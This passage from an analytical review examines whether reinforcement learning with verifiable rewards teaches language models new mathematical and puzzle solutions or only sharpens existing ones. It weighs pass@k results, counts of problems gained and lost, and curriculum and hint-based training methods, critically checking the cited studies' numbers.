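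Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gains on such puzzles. Training may combine skills that the starting model already has separately, such as making single moves and writing them in the right structure. It may also teach the model to follow format instructions, which they think matters especially for dice and boxnet. However, they had already corrected many format errors before scoring, which weakens the second explanation. Any errors they missed would have to be common to account for a 15-point gap.

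Long training hurt performance on other puzzles from the same collection. The starting model solved every power-function problem within 32 attempts, while the trained model solved 90% no matter how many attempts it got. On questions about family relationships, the starting model solved 100% within 1,024 attempts and the trained model solved 88%.

### Whether the starting model was ready

According to one explanation, which Wu and colleagues attribute to other researchers, the losses appear mainly where the starting model was already well trained, and reinforcement learning can add new abilities elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' smaller experiments allow a rough check, because they gave several models the same 1,547 mathematics problems and 256 attempts at each. Adding up their counts over the six tests gives:

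| Starting model | Training | Solved before | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | reinforcement learning | 865 | 83 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reinforcement learning | 1,256 | 48 | 112 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning, 300 steps | 1,345 | 12 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | supervised | 1,256 | 101 | 50 |

The weakest starting model, OLMo-2 1B, gained the most from reinforcement learning and the distilled model gained the least. This fits the explanation, but part of the pattern arises because a weak model has more unsolved problems to gain. As a share of the problems each model had failed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most (16%), followed by OLMo (12%) and the distilled model (6%).

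Luck could also account for much of the OLMo result. A weak model solves many problems so rarely that 256 attempts may or may not include a success, which may mostly explain the large number of gains. Among 187 changes, a split at least as uneven as 83 to 104 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The distilled model's split of 12 to 90 is far too uneven to be due to chance.

In the distilled model's run, the balance between problems gained and lost also worsened over time. After 30 steps the model had gained 25 problems and lost 38. After 300 steps it had gained 12 and lost 90. The run didn't use the ProRL measures, so it doesn't show what resets would have done, but it does show that more steps alone can shrink the gains and increase the losses.

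The two Qwen2.5-Math-7B rows compare supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same problem collection, DeepMath-103K. Supervised training gained twice as many problems as reinforcement learning and lost fewer than half as many. On MATH500, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, 85.0% against 78.2%, but lower with 16 or more. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning objective itself causes the shrinkage.

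That goes further than the experiment allows, because the two runs used the same problems but the supervised run also had written solutions to imitate. The comparison does show that a 7B model of this kind could learn to solve more problems, and that this particular reinforcement learning run didn't teach it to solve most of them.

Poor preparation can't be enough on its own to produce expansion, either. *Scaling Up RL* reports hardly any progress on some of the puzzle categories where the starting model lacked basic skills. Expansion seems most likely when the model can solve easy examples or separate steps but rarely puts them together, which fits the dice and boxnet results. This explanation is plausible, but the models compared also differ in size, data and training method, and no study in this group varied only one model's preparation and then gave each version the same long run.

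### A long run that never started

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) compares the original Qwen3-14B with a version trained for 200 steps of ordinary RLVR, using 30 mathematics problems. The trained model did 2.1 points better with one attempt per problem and about 4.8 points better with 4 to 16. With 64 attempts, the original solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the original had failed. Verma cancelled a planned longer run because he concluded that more training would only sharpen the model further.

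He calls the result "decisive for our stack" but not a general theorem. He also notes that 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate, and that he never tested the ProRL recipe, which uses resets and varied tasks.

The test was too small to support even the narrower conclusion. The difference at 64 attempts is a single problem. ProRL version 2 solved about 5.7% of the problems that its starting model had failed. If a run on Qwen3-14B expanded the solvable set at the same rate, it would have a 56% chance of solving none of ten such problems. Saving the money may have been sensible, given how many problems the ProRL models lost the ability to solve, but Verma's test could not have shown whether a long run would solve any new problems.

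## Can a model learn new solutions while its large-k score falls?

The ProRL models began solving some problems but stopped solving a larger number, so a net loss can hide gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary RLVR pushes pass@256 down whatever the model learns, because most of its updates go to problems that already count as solved under this score.

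### One success in eight

Suppose one of a model's eight rollouts on a training problem is correct. If the success probability is therefore 1/8, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)^256 = 1 − 1.4 × 10^−15

and no update can noticeably improve it. More generally, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256 the multiplier is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10^−13 at p = 1/8.

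Further updates on the problem can still make the model more reliable, but they also favour whichever correct solutions happened to come up, so the model's answers grow more alike. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this narrowing partly to the reward, which gives no credit for variety. Yuan and colleagues call it overtraining to update on a problem whose contribution to the chosen score can no longer rise. For pass@256, that includes every problem the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

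The argument is too strong for two reasons. First, one success in eight attempts doesn't show that p is 1/8. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts produces a success in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so an update on it could still raise it. Second, all problems share the model's parameters, so an update on a solved problem can make an unsolved one easier.

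### Fifteen epochs for 0.4 points

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the set. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, the model kept improving on its training problems, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

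The researchers then averaged the scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench, two harder tests. Between epoch 5 and epoch 20, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The gain was too small to justify the loss, which stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided. But the base model's average pass@256 was 79.7%, so about half of the decline from the base model had already happened by epoch 5, when pass@1 was still improving quickly.

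### Problems that enter and leave

The group also tracked individual problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 711 and failed 265. At epoch 2, the model in training solved 70 of those 265. At epoch 20, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

None of these problems was in the training set, so every gain must have come from updates on other problems. Most of those updates were on problems with at least one success. The paper's own counts therefore contradict its claim that such updates can't add problems to the solvable set.

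Some of the changes are luck, since a model can fail a very hard problem in one round of 256 attempts and solve it in the next without having changed. Yuan and colleagues work out how surprising each change would be. Suppose the two rounds of 256 attempts contain c correct answers in total. If training changed nothing, the chance that all c fall in the later round is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. The table sorts the changes at epoch 20 by the number of correct answers in the round that solved the problem:

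| Correct answers out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so most of the losses are real. The gains are less certain because at epoch 2, too, only three of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers.

One control would be to draw another 256 answers from the untrained model and count how many of the 265 problems it now solves. The paper doesn't include this test, but its base-model scores allow an estimate, because a second round would raise the number of attempts from 256 to 512. When attempts doubled from 128 to 256, the base model's score rose by 3.4 points on OlympiadBench, 4.3 on Minerva and 10.1 on AIME 2025, or about 38 problems in total. If the next doubling added as many, 38 problems would become solvable without any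 training. The true figure is probably a little lower, since these gains usually shrink. The 70 problems gained by epoch 2 are well above this estimate, but the count at epoch 20 is only 38, so the final count alone is not evidence that the finished model could solve anything new.

Yuan and colleagues also point out that half of the 265 problems entered the set at one or more of six checkpoints, and that 68 did so at two in a row. But with six checkpoints, a problem has six chances to enter by luck. A problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts would often enter at two in a row even if the model didn't change. Repeated success shows that the trained model can solve a problem, but not that the problem was harder before training.

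Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of selection effect directly. They picked eight problems that their mixed model had solved within 16 attempts but the base and trained models had not. The mixed model's success rate on these problems was 9.4% in those 16 attempts and fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts.

Scoring may also explain some of the early gains. In the overtraining paper's main results table, the base model solves about 766 of these problems, not 711. That table counts a correct answer in any box in the response, while the tracking experiment may have used a stricter rule. If so, some problems may have counted as newly solved only because the model learned where to put the answer. Length limits can have the same effect. The tracking experiment limited responses to 4,096 tokens, while *POPE* (2026) allowed a 4B model up to 32,000 in its pass@k tests.

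### Training on the failures

The group also trained versions of the model that each updated only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts (zero, one, four or eight). The version that updated only on problems with zero successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on difficult tests. Versions that updated on problems with more successes tended to lose more pass@256.

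GRPO makes no update when all eight rollouts in a group fail, so these runs needed a different rule. Each wrong rollout gets a reward of −1, and the algorithm makes all eight less probable. This shifts probability from the model's most common mistakes to other outputs, including rare correct answers.

The improvement may therefore come mostly from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Eight failures are a poor sign that a problem is out of reach, because by the paper's calculation, a model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem would still fail all eight attempts 87% of the time. The result is good evidence that training on failures can raise pass@256, but weak evidence that it teaches solutions the base model lacked.

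Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) turns the overtraining argument into a training rule. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then uses a problem's eight rollouts to calculate how much a small improvement on that problem would raise pass@k on average. For k = 256, the value is 8.73 if no rollout succeeded, 0.27 if one did and less than 0.01 if more did. In practice, the group set k to 16, which puts 67% of the weight on problems with no success, 23% on those with one and the rest on those with two or three. Problems with four or more successes get no update. The method also cuts the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3, a change taken from earlier work.

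| Test | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Ordinary RLVR here means REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm the group tried. With BBG, the model does much better on the first attempt and no worse at 256 attempts, so the shrinkage is avoidable. However, on OlympiadBench and Minerva it only matches the base model at 256 attempts, and the gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30.

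These figures come from one run per method on one 7B model. BBG's scores on OlympiadBench and Minerva are also identical at 1, 4 and 8 attempts, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Where in an answer the variety disappears

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied the narrowing with Countdown, a game in which the player uses each of three or four numbers once to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Because a program can list every solution, the researchers could measure coverage, the share of all valid solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts. They also grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

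They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new problems:

| | Base model | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Pass@256 | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

Zhou and Li measure the decline from step 50 rather than from the base model, because the base model writes fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format. The final model is better than the base model on all three measures, so comparing only those two would miss that the large-k score rose and then fell within a single run.

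The model solved 33 problems at step 50 that it no longer solved at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts. This may not mean it lost the ability to solve them, because none of the final model's 320 original answers to these problems was in a form the checker could read. The researchers acknowledge that the result mixes formatting failures with failures to find solutions. Test answers were also limited to 256 tokens, a quarter of the training limit, so the model may have run out of tokens before finding a solution.

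To find where the narrowing happens, Zhou and Li took correct solutions written by their solver and compared the probability the model gave them at steps 25 and 275. The average token became about 90 times less probable before the first arithmetic operation and about 1.3 times less probable after it. These per-token figures exaggerate the difference over a whole solution, because the opening before the first operation is only a couple of tokens long, but that opening still accounts for about three quarters of the total drop.

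The model could sometimes finish solutions that it now rarely started. At step 275, it completed a solution with a given opening in 1.8% of attempts. When Zhou and Li began the answer with that opening ("Let me try: 4 *"), it succeeded in 21.2% of attempts, compared with about 7% for choosing the remaining steps at random. The effect was much weaker on problems with four numbers, where the model succeeded in 4.9% of attempts, compared with 1.3% for random choice.

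If the loss is in the opening, changes that affect it should bring back variety. Zhou and Li tried several on 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each:

| Change to the step-275 model | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Higher temperature | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blending some later layers with their step-50 weights | 30.5% | 15.2% |
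| Taking half the answers from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the weights raised coverage by 37% with no sign of a loss in pass@1. The paper's conclusion describes restoring "up to 38% of solution coverage", but that percentage is relative to the trained model's 11.1%. Measured against the fall from 33.7% during training, blending recovered roughly a fifth of the lost coverage. This comparison is rough because the earlier figures come from more attempts and more problems.

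The same pattern appeared in larger models on ordinary mathematics tests. In the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models from SimpleRL-Zoo, the variety of first calculations fell by 30% and 41% after training, while pass@64 hardly changed. On one word problem about cookies, the 7B base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, but it still solved the problem.

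OLMo-3 7B kept most of this variety through supervised training, preference training and then RLVR, and its pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%. The model, the training data and the order of the stages all differ in that comparison, so it doesn't show which of them preserved the variety.

### Protecting rare solutions

Results on Countdown, a small, artificial game, don't show which mathematics problems a model loses the ability to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), by a different Zhou, sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. It predicts that the losses fall mainly on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in under 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

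Zhou's explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, while updates on easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. A rare solution can therefore become even rarer before it earns a reward. Once it has nearly disappeared, raising the temperature shouldn't bring it back.

Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), works as follows:

1. The original base model writes eight answers to each training problem.
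2. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual.
3. If none is correct, the problem contributes only a penalty for moving away from the base model's answers.
4. The base model writes new answers every 100 steps, so that one unlucky group doesn't settle a problem's treatment for good.

This is nearly the opposite of BBG, which gives the most weight to problems with no successes. Both methods reportedly protect pass@256, perhaps because each limits how much updates on easy problems hurt performance on hard ones. BBG drops those updates, and PBA holds the model in place on the hard problems. No study here compares the two on the same model and data.

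Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO and three times with PBA, then tested the models on Omni-MATH. The base model scored 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. The GRPO models scored 25.1% and 68.3%, and the PBA models scored 29.0% and 73.0%. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, the GRPO models lost 654 boundary problems on average and the PBA models lost 91. Two simpler measures also helped in single runs. Stopping GRPO at step 300 gave 70.2% with 256 attempts, and leaving the protected problems out of training gave 70.5%.

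The evidence covers only one model family and two mathematics tests, one of which leaves almost no room for improvement. Another table in the same paper lists 201 problems lost by GRPO across all groups, which can't be right if it lost 654 in one group of the same set, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match, to the decimal, eight figures that Yue and colleagues published in 2025, even though their run lasted 150 steps and Zhou's lasted 1,000. Zhou's own three GRPO runs differ by up to 1.7 points at pass@1, so separate experiments would be very unlikely to match exactly. The idea may be sound, but these numbers need an independent check.

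### What a falling score leaves open

A decline in pass@256 shows that training made the model worse for someone who can draw 256 answers and check them all. The model may still have learned new solutions, though the overtraining argument doesn't establish that it did. To find out, researchers would need to count the problems the model became able to solve and those it could no longer solve, and give the starting model enough further attempts to rule out chance differences.

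*AuXSpec* (2026) gives one such count for a 27B model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do. On a test of about 300 problems, with 256 attempts at each, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The last doubling of attempts added 2.7 points to the starting model's score, about eight problems, so luck is unlikely to explain the 33. In this case the large-k score also rose, from 85.7% to 96.3%.

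*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) includes the control that the overtraining study lacks. The pretrained model got up to 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems. It was still practically unable to produce complete solutions to the hardest ones, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reliably found them within 16 attempts.

Even a confirmed gain may not involve a new idea. Yang took problems that a trained model had solved and its starting model had failed, and used language models to identify steps that appeared only in the successful solution. A human reader checked a random sample of 50 pairs and confirmed fewer than half of the claimed differences. Of ten confirmed steps, nine appeared elsewhere in the starting model's answers.

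## Can training be designed to teach problems the base model always fails?

A model can know every step of a solution and still fail the problem, because a single wrong step usually spoils the answer. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, the model gets each step right 40% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance of getting all ten right is

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 2.6%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9^10 ≈ 35%, and 256 attempts will practically always include a correct one.

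This is sharpening if we judge each step separately, because the starting model could already perform each one some of the time. If we judge the whole problem, it is expansion at 256 attempts but sharpening at 20,000, because with that many attempts the starting model would have an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once. For longer problems, no realistic number of attempts would be enough for the starting model. On a thirty-step problem, it would succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and the trained model about once in 24. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, even though none of the individual steps are new.

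A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. On the ten-step problem, only about one in 1,200 groups of eight rollouts contains a success, while on a single step, 98% of such groups contain both right and wrong answers. A model could therefore learn the steps from one-step exercises and then solve long problems that it had never solved in practice. This works only if it also knows which step comes next and carries each result forward.

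### Training on single steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on symbolic puzzles that a program generates from unfamiliar rules. In one puzzle, the model adds letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. Other puzzles involve coded moves along a line, knitting instructions that cancel each other, and turns of a Rubik's cube. The researchers used GRPO to train six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

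They counted a problem as out of reach if the starting model failed all 128 attempts, and as learned only if the trained model solved it in at least 12.5% of its attempts. After training, 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems met this standard, and the trained models solved those problems about 60% of the time on average. Luck can't explain improvements this large. After 128 failures, the highest plausible success rate is about 2.3%, and at that rate a second round of 128 attempts would reach sixteen successes, the 12.5% threshold, about one time in ten million.

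However, 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The researchers give the example of a problem with five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, which a model would solve in 0.24% of attempts. The model would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, although they write that it would have no successes. Its chance would rise to 92% with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME24. With more attempts, the starting model would probably have solved some of the problems counted as new.

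The evidence for the mechanism is better. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of operations rose, and the product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But the average reward on single operations started near zero, and the checker required an exact match with one standard form of the answer, so part of what the models learned may have been how to format the answer.

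Training also made the models worse at some operations. The Llama and Gemma models improved a lot on operations they had been bad at but got worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to training for the average reward over all problems, which an update can raise by helping many problems even if it hurts a few. Because the success rates of a problem's operations multiply, a drop from 90% to 45% on one operation makes every problem that uses it once half as likely to be solved, and every problem that uses it twice a quarter as likely.

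### Knowing the steps without being able to combine them

The symbolic puzzles state which operations to perform, so a model mostly needs to carry them out accurately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations. They invented 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct worked answers, and trained it on those answers with the definitions removed from the prompts. The model could then apply a function from its name alone.

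In the second stage, the prompts contained only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and the model received a reward for producing the right final string. The researchers trained the model on one set of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

| Second-stage training | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
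| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Supervised training on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

The model got 90% of single functions right but solved under a quarter of the pairs and almost none of the triples. If accuracy on single functions were all that mattered, it should have solved 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. The gap shows that it could apply functions individually but could not reliably chain them. Training on pairs taught it to chain, and the skill carried over to longer chains and to functions it had not practised in combination. Training on pairs of string functions also raised the score on three-level Countdown problems to 35%, provided the model had first learned Countdown's basic operations.

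The supervised row shows that exposure to pairs is not enough. That model imitated correct worked answers to the same two-function problems but did far worse than the model trained with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary mathematics, where supervised training enabled the model to solve more new problems than reinforcement learning did. But their supervised run used written solutions to problems the model couldn't solve, whereas Yuan and colleagues used only correct answers to the practice pairs.

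In other experiments too, practice on separate skills often failed to transfer to problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

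*Composition-RL* (2026) joins two ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. A 4B model trained on these pairs averaged 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% for a 4B model trained on the original problems. The gain for a 14B model was smaller, from 70% to 80%. These are single-attempt averages, so they don't show whether the models learned to solve problems that the base model always fails. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found similar transfer in Countdown, to larger sets of numbers and to solution structures that were new to the model, but the models stayed weak on some lopsided structures.

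*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the string experiment. Its model had learned separate kinds of arithmetic problem, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts didn't improve it at all unless the earlier supervised data had included some two-part chains. The results probably differ because reinforcement learning began at different levels of difficulty. A model that has never chained two parts will hardly ever complete three to five, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. In the string experiment, Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model already solved occasionally. In both experiments, the model learned first from problems it could already sometimes solve, then improved on problems it had rarely or never solved.

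### Partial credit

In some families of problems, even the easiest are too hard for the model to solve occasionally. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) built one such family from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. The paper turned the game into a small programming language with new puzzles, so no solutions in this language could have been in the pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below about 0.02%.

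Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Scores improved for about 100 steps, then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from a checkpoint in this warm-up. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. The finished model solved all 100 test puzzles.

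The long wait before the rise is plausible given the number of samples. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If one program in 10,000 were correct, a success would appear about every 13 steps. The warm-up only had to raise the model to that success rate for the ordinary algorithm to have something to reinforce.

This is clear evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from no successes to nearly perfect performance without showing it a solution. The result depended on unusual conditions, though. A program that passes seven of ten tests can get partial credit, but most mathematics problems have only a final answer to check. The test puzzles also came from the same family as the training puzzles, so learning one strategy may have made them all solvable at once. In related tests, Sun and colleagues found that trained models handled harder versions and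 new combinations of familiar tasks but kept failing tasks that needed a qualitatively different approach.

### A few solutions from a teacher

For mathematics, Cai and colleagues supply the missing successes from a stronger model. They call the method boundary-aware curriculum RL and repeat these steps three times:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, in three separate rounds. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the model needed before its first success, and put the problems it never solved in a group of their own.
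2. They pick between 20 and 43 problems, some solved only after dozens of attempts and some never solved. A teacher model, which the paper doesn't name, writes a solution to each. Its instructions ask for a clear chain of deductions, a check halfway through, a look at an alternative method and a final review. The student model then trains on these solutions by imitation.
3. The student trains with ordinary GRPO on part of the problem collection. The researchers choose the part that leans towards hard problems but still includes enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

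Step 2 gives preference to the unsolved problems closest to being solvable. The model failed every attempt at all of them, so it's unclear how closeness is measured.

They tested the method on five starting models, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. In the table below, the first three columns of figures show pass@256 averaged over the three tests. The last two show numbers of individual problems, with the losses calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

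| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum RL | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 39 | 6 |

Together the models gained 226 problems and lost 38, nearly the reverse of what Wu and colleagues counted after long reinforcement learning runs. The advantage also holds at different numbers of attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solves 21% of the problems with 64 attempts and 40% with 256. It solves 17% and 27% after ordinary RLVR, and 31% and 52% after curriculum RL.

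Two inconsistencies in the paper make the size of the gain uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply that the starting model failed 53 problems, but the problem count lists 86. If the percentages are right, failures fell only from 53 to 42. The main results also list 63.9% as Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score on MATH500 after curriculum RL, but the full curve gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

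The starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B gets 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt here, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, gets only 15.2%. A tight limit on answer length or a strict checker could produce such scores, in which case part of the gain may come from changes in answer format.

Cai and colleagues present the method as a way for models to keep improving, but results on the training problems offer limited support for this. The number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B never solved fell from 61 to 49 after the first round and ended at 51. For the instruction-tuned version, it fell from 113 to 41 and ended at 45. Only Qwen3-8B kept improving, from 88 to 71, then 58, then 48.

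### Hints that shrink

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, also use a teacher, but they don't train the student to reproduce its text. They had Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 2,000 competition problems 64 times and kept the 147 it never solved. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, then wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem. The researchers dropped the problems the teacher got wrong and kept the 128 with the shortest text. They could now show the student any fraction of a solution in its prompt before asking for a complete answer. With more of the solution visible, the untrained student succeeded more often:

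| Share of the teacher's steps shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

A quarter of the solution is enough to give GRPO mixed groups on a third of the problems. (The 2.2% in the first column also shows that "unsolvable" is too strong a word for this set. At that rate, up to about half the problems would yield a success in 256 attempts.)

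The training rule, Monotone Frontier Curriculum, then withdraws the hints. Each problem has a maximum hint length, which starts at the full solution. On each visit to a problem, the program picks a random length between zero and that maximum, and the student writes eight answers. If at least half are right, the chosen length becomes the new maximum. Otherwise the maximum stays the same, so it never rises. By the end of training, about 60% of visits came without any hint. An earlier method, which lengthens the hints again after failures, levelled off at about 40%.

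Zhu and Han tested the models without hints on the 90 problems from AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. With 256 attempts, Qwen3-1.7B solved 57.8% before training, 60.0% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems, and 70.0% after the hint curriculum on the 128. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were about 40%, 44% and 54%. The curriculum model led at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gain over the starting model is 11 problems, and a similar gain on the second model makes luck an unlikely explanation. The averages may still hide problems that the starting model solved and the trained model no longer does.

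The researchers also describe the method as about 16 times more data-efficient than ordinary GRPO, but this refers to the number of training problems, not the amount of computation. Both runs lasted 1,200 steps with 128 problems per step, so the student wrote about 9,600 answers to each problem in the 128-problem run and about 600 to each in the 2,000-problem run.

### What came from outside

Ordinary RLVR already relies on outside information, since somebody has to supply the correct answers. The methods above add more, in very different amounts:

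| Method | Added from outside | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, single steps | exercises that isolate each operation | combining the operations |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs of functions | definitions of the functions, and exercises that pair them | how to chain functions, including three or more |
| Sun and colleagues, partial credit | a score for each test a program passes | the whole program |
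| Cai and colleagues, curriculum RL | 60 to 103 complete solutions per model, as text to imitate | extending them to other problems |
| Zhu and Han, shrinking hints | 128 solutions, shown in the prompt | complete answers, with less and less help |

The cases in which a model found solutions without a teacher's text all involve artificial tasks. The two methods that enlarged the set of solvable problems in competition mathematics both used a teacher, so one can fairly object that part of their gain is distillation. If a solution depends on an idea that the student would write once in 100,000 attempts, a hint containing that idea replaces a search too long for any training run. The student may later produce the solution unaided, but it got the idea from the teacher.

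The objection applies most directly to curriculum RL, because the student imitates whole solutions. The Llama model saw only 60 solutions and solved 90 more test problems, so copied answers can't account for all of its gains. But the students may have picked up the habits of the teacher, which was instructed to check its work and consider alternatives. Distillation alone can raise the whole pass@k curve, as it did in the 2025 study. Cai and colleagues compare their method only with the starting model and ordinary RLVR. Without a model that stopped training after imitating the teacher's solutions, nobody can tell how much the later reinforcement learning added.

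As a control, Zhu and Han trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the full teacher solutions to the same 128 problems. Its average first-attempt score over nine tests rose from 36.8% to 39.8%, compared with 47.3% for the hint curriculum. Zhu and Han conclude that the curriculum's gains don't come from distillation.

The control shows that copying these 128 texts is not enough, but the conclusion goes too far. Ordinary GRPO, without a teacher, reached 44.3% on the same average, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for most of the difference between imitation and the hint curriculum. The imitation run was also much shorter, with 50 updates over about 15 minutes, against 1,200 updates over about 90 hours for the curriculum. And a hint can pass information to the student without an imitation step, because when the student copies a line from the hint into a correct answer, GRPO makes that line more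 probable.

Zhu and Han also tested the model trained by imitation only on first attempts. Their pass@k comparison includes the starting model, ordinary GRPO and three kinds of hint curriculum, but not the imitation model. Their evidence against distillation therefore concerns reliability. They have no such control for the ten-point lead over ordinary GRPO at 256 attempts, which is their evidence for a larger set of solvable problems.

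## Does the answer change when the model can use tools?

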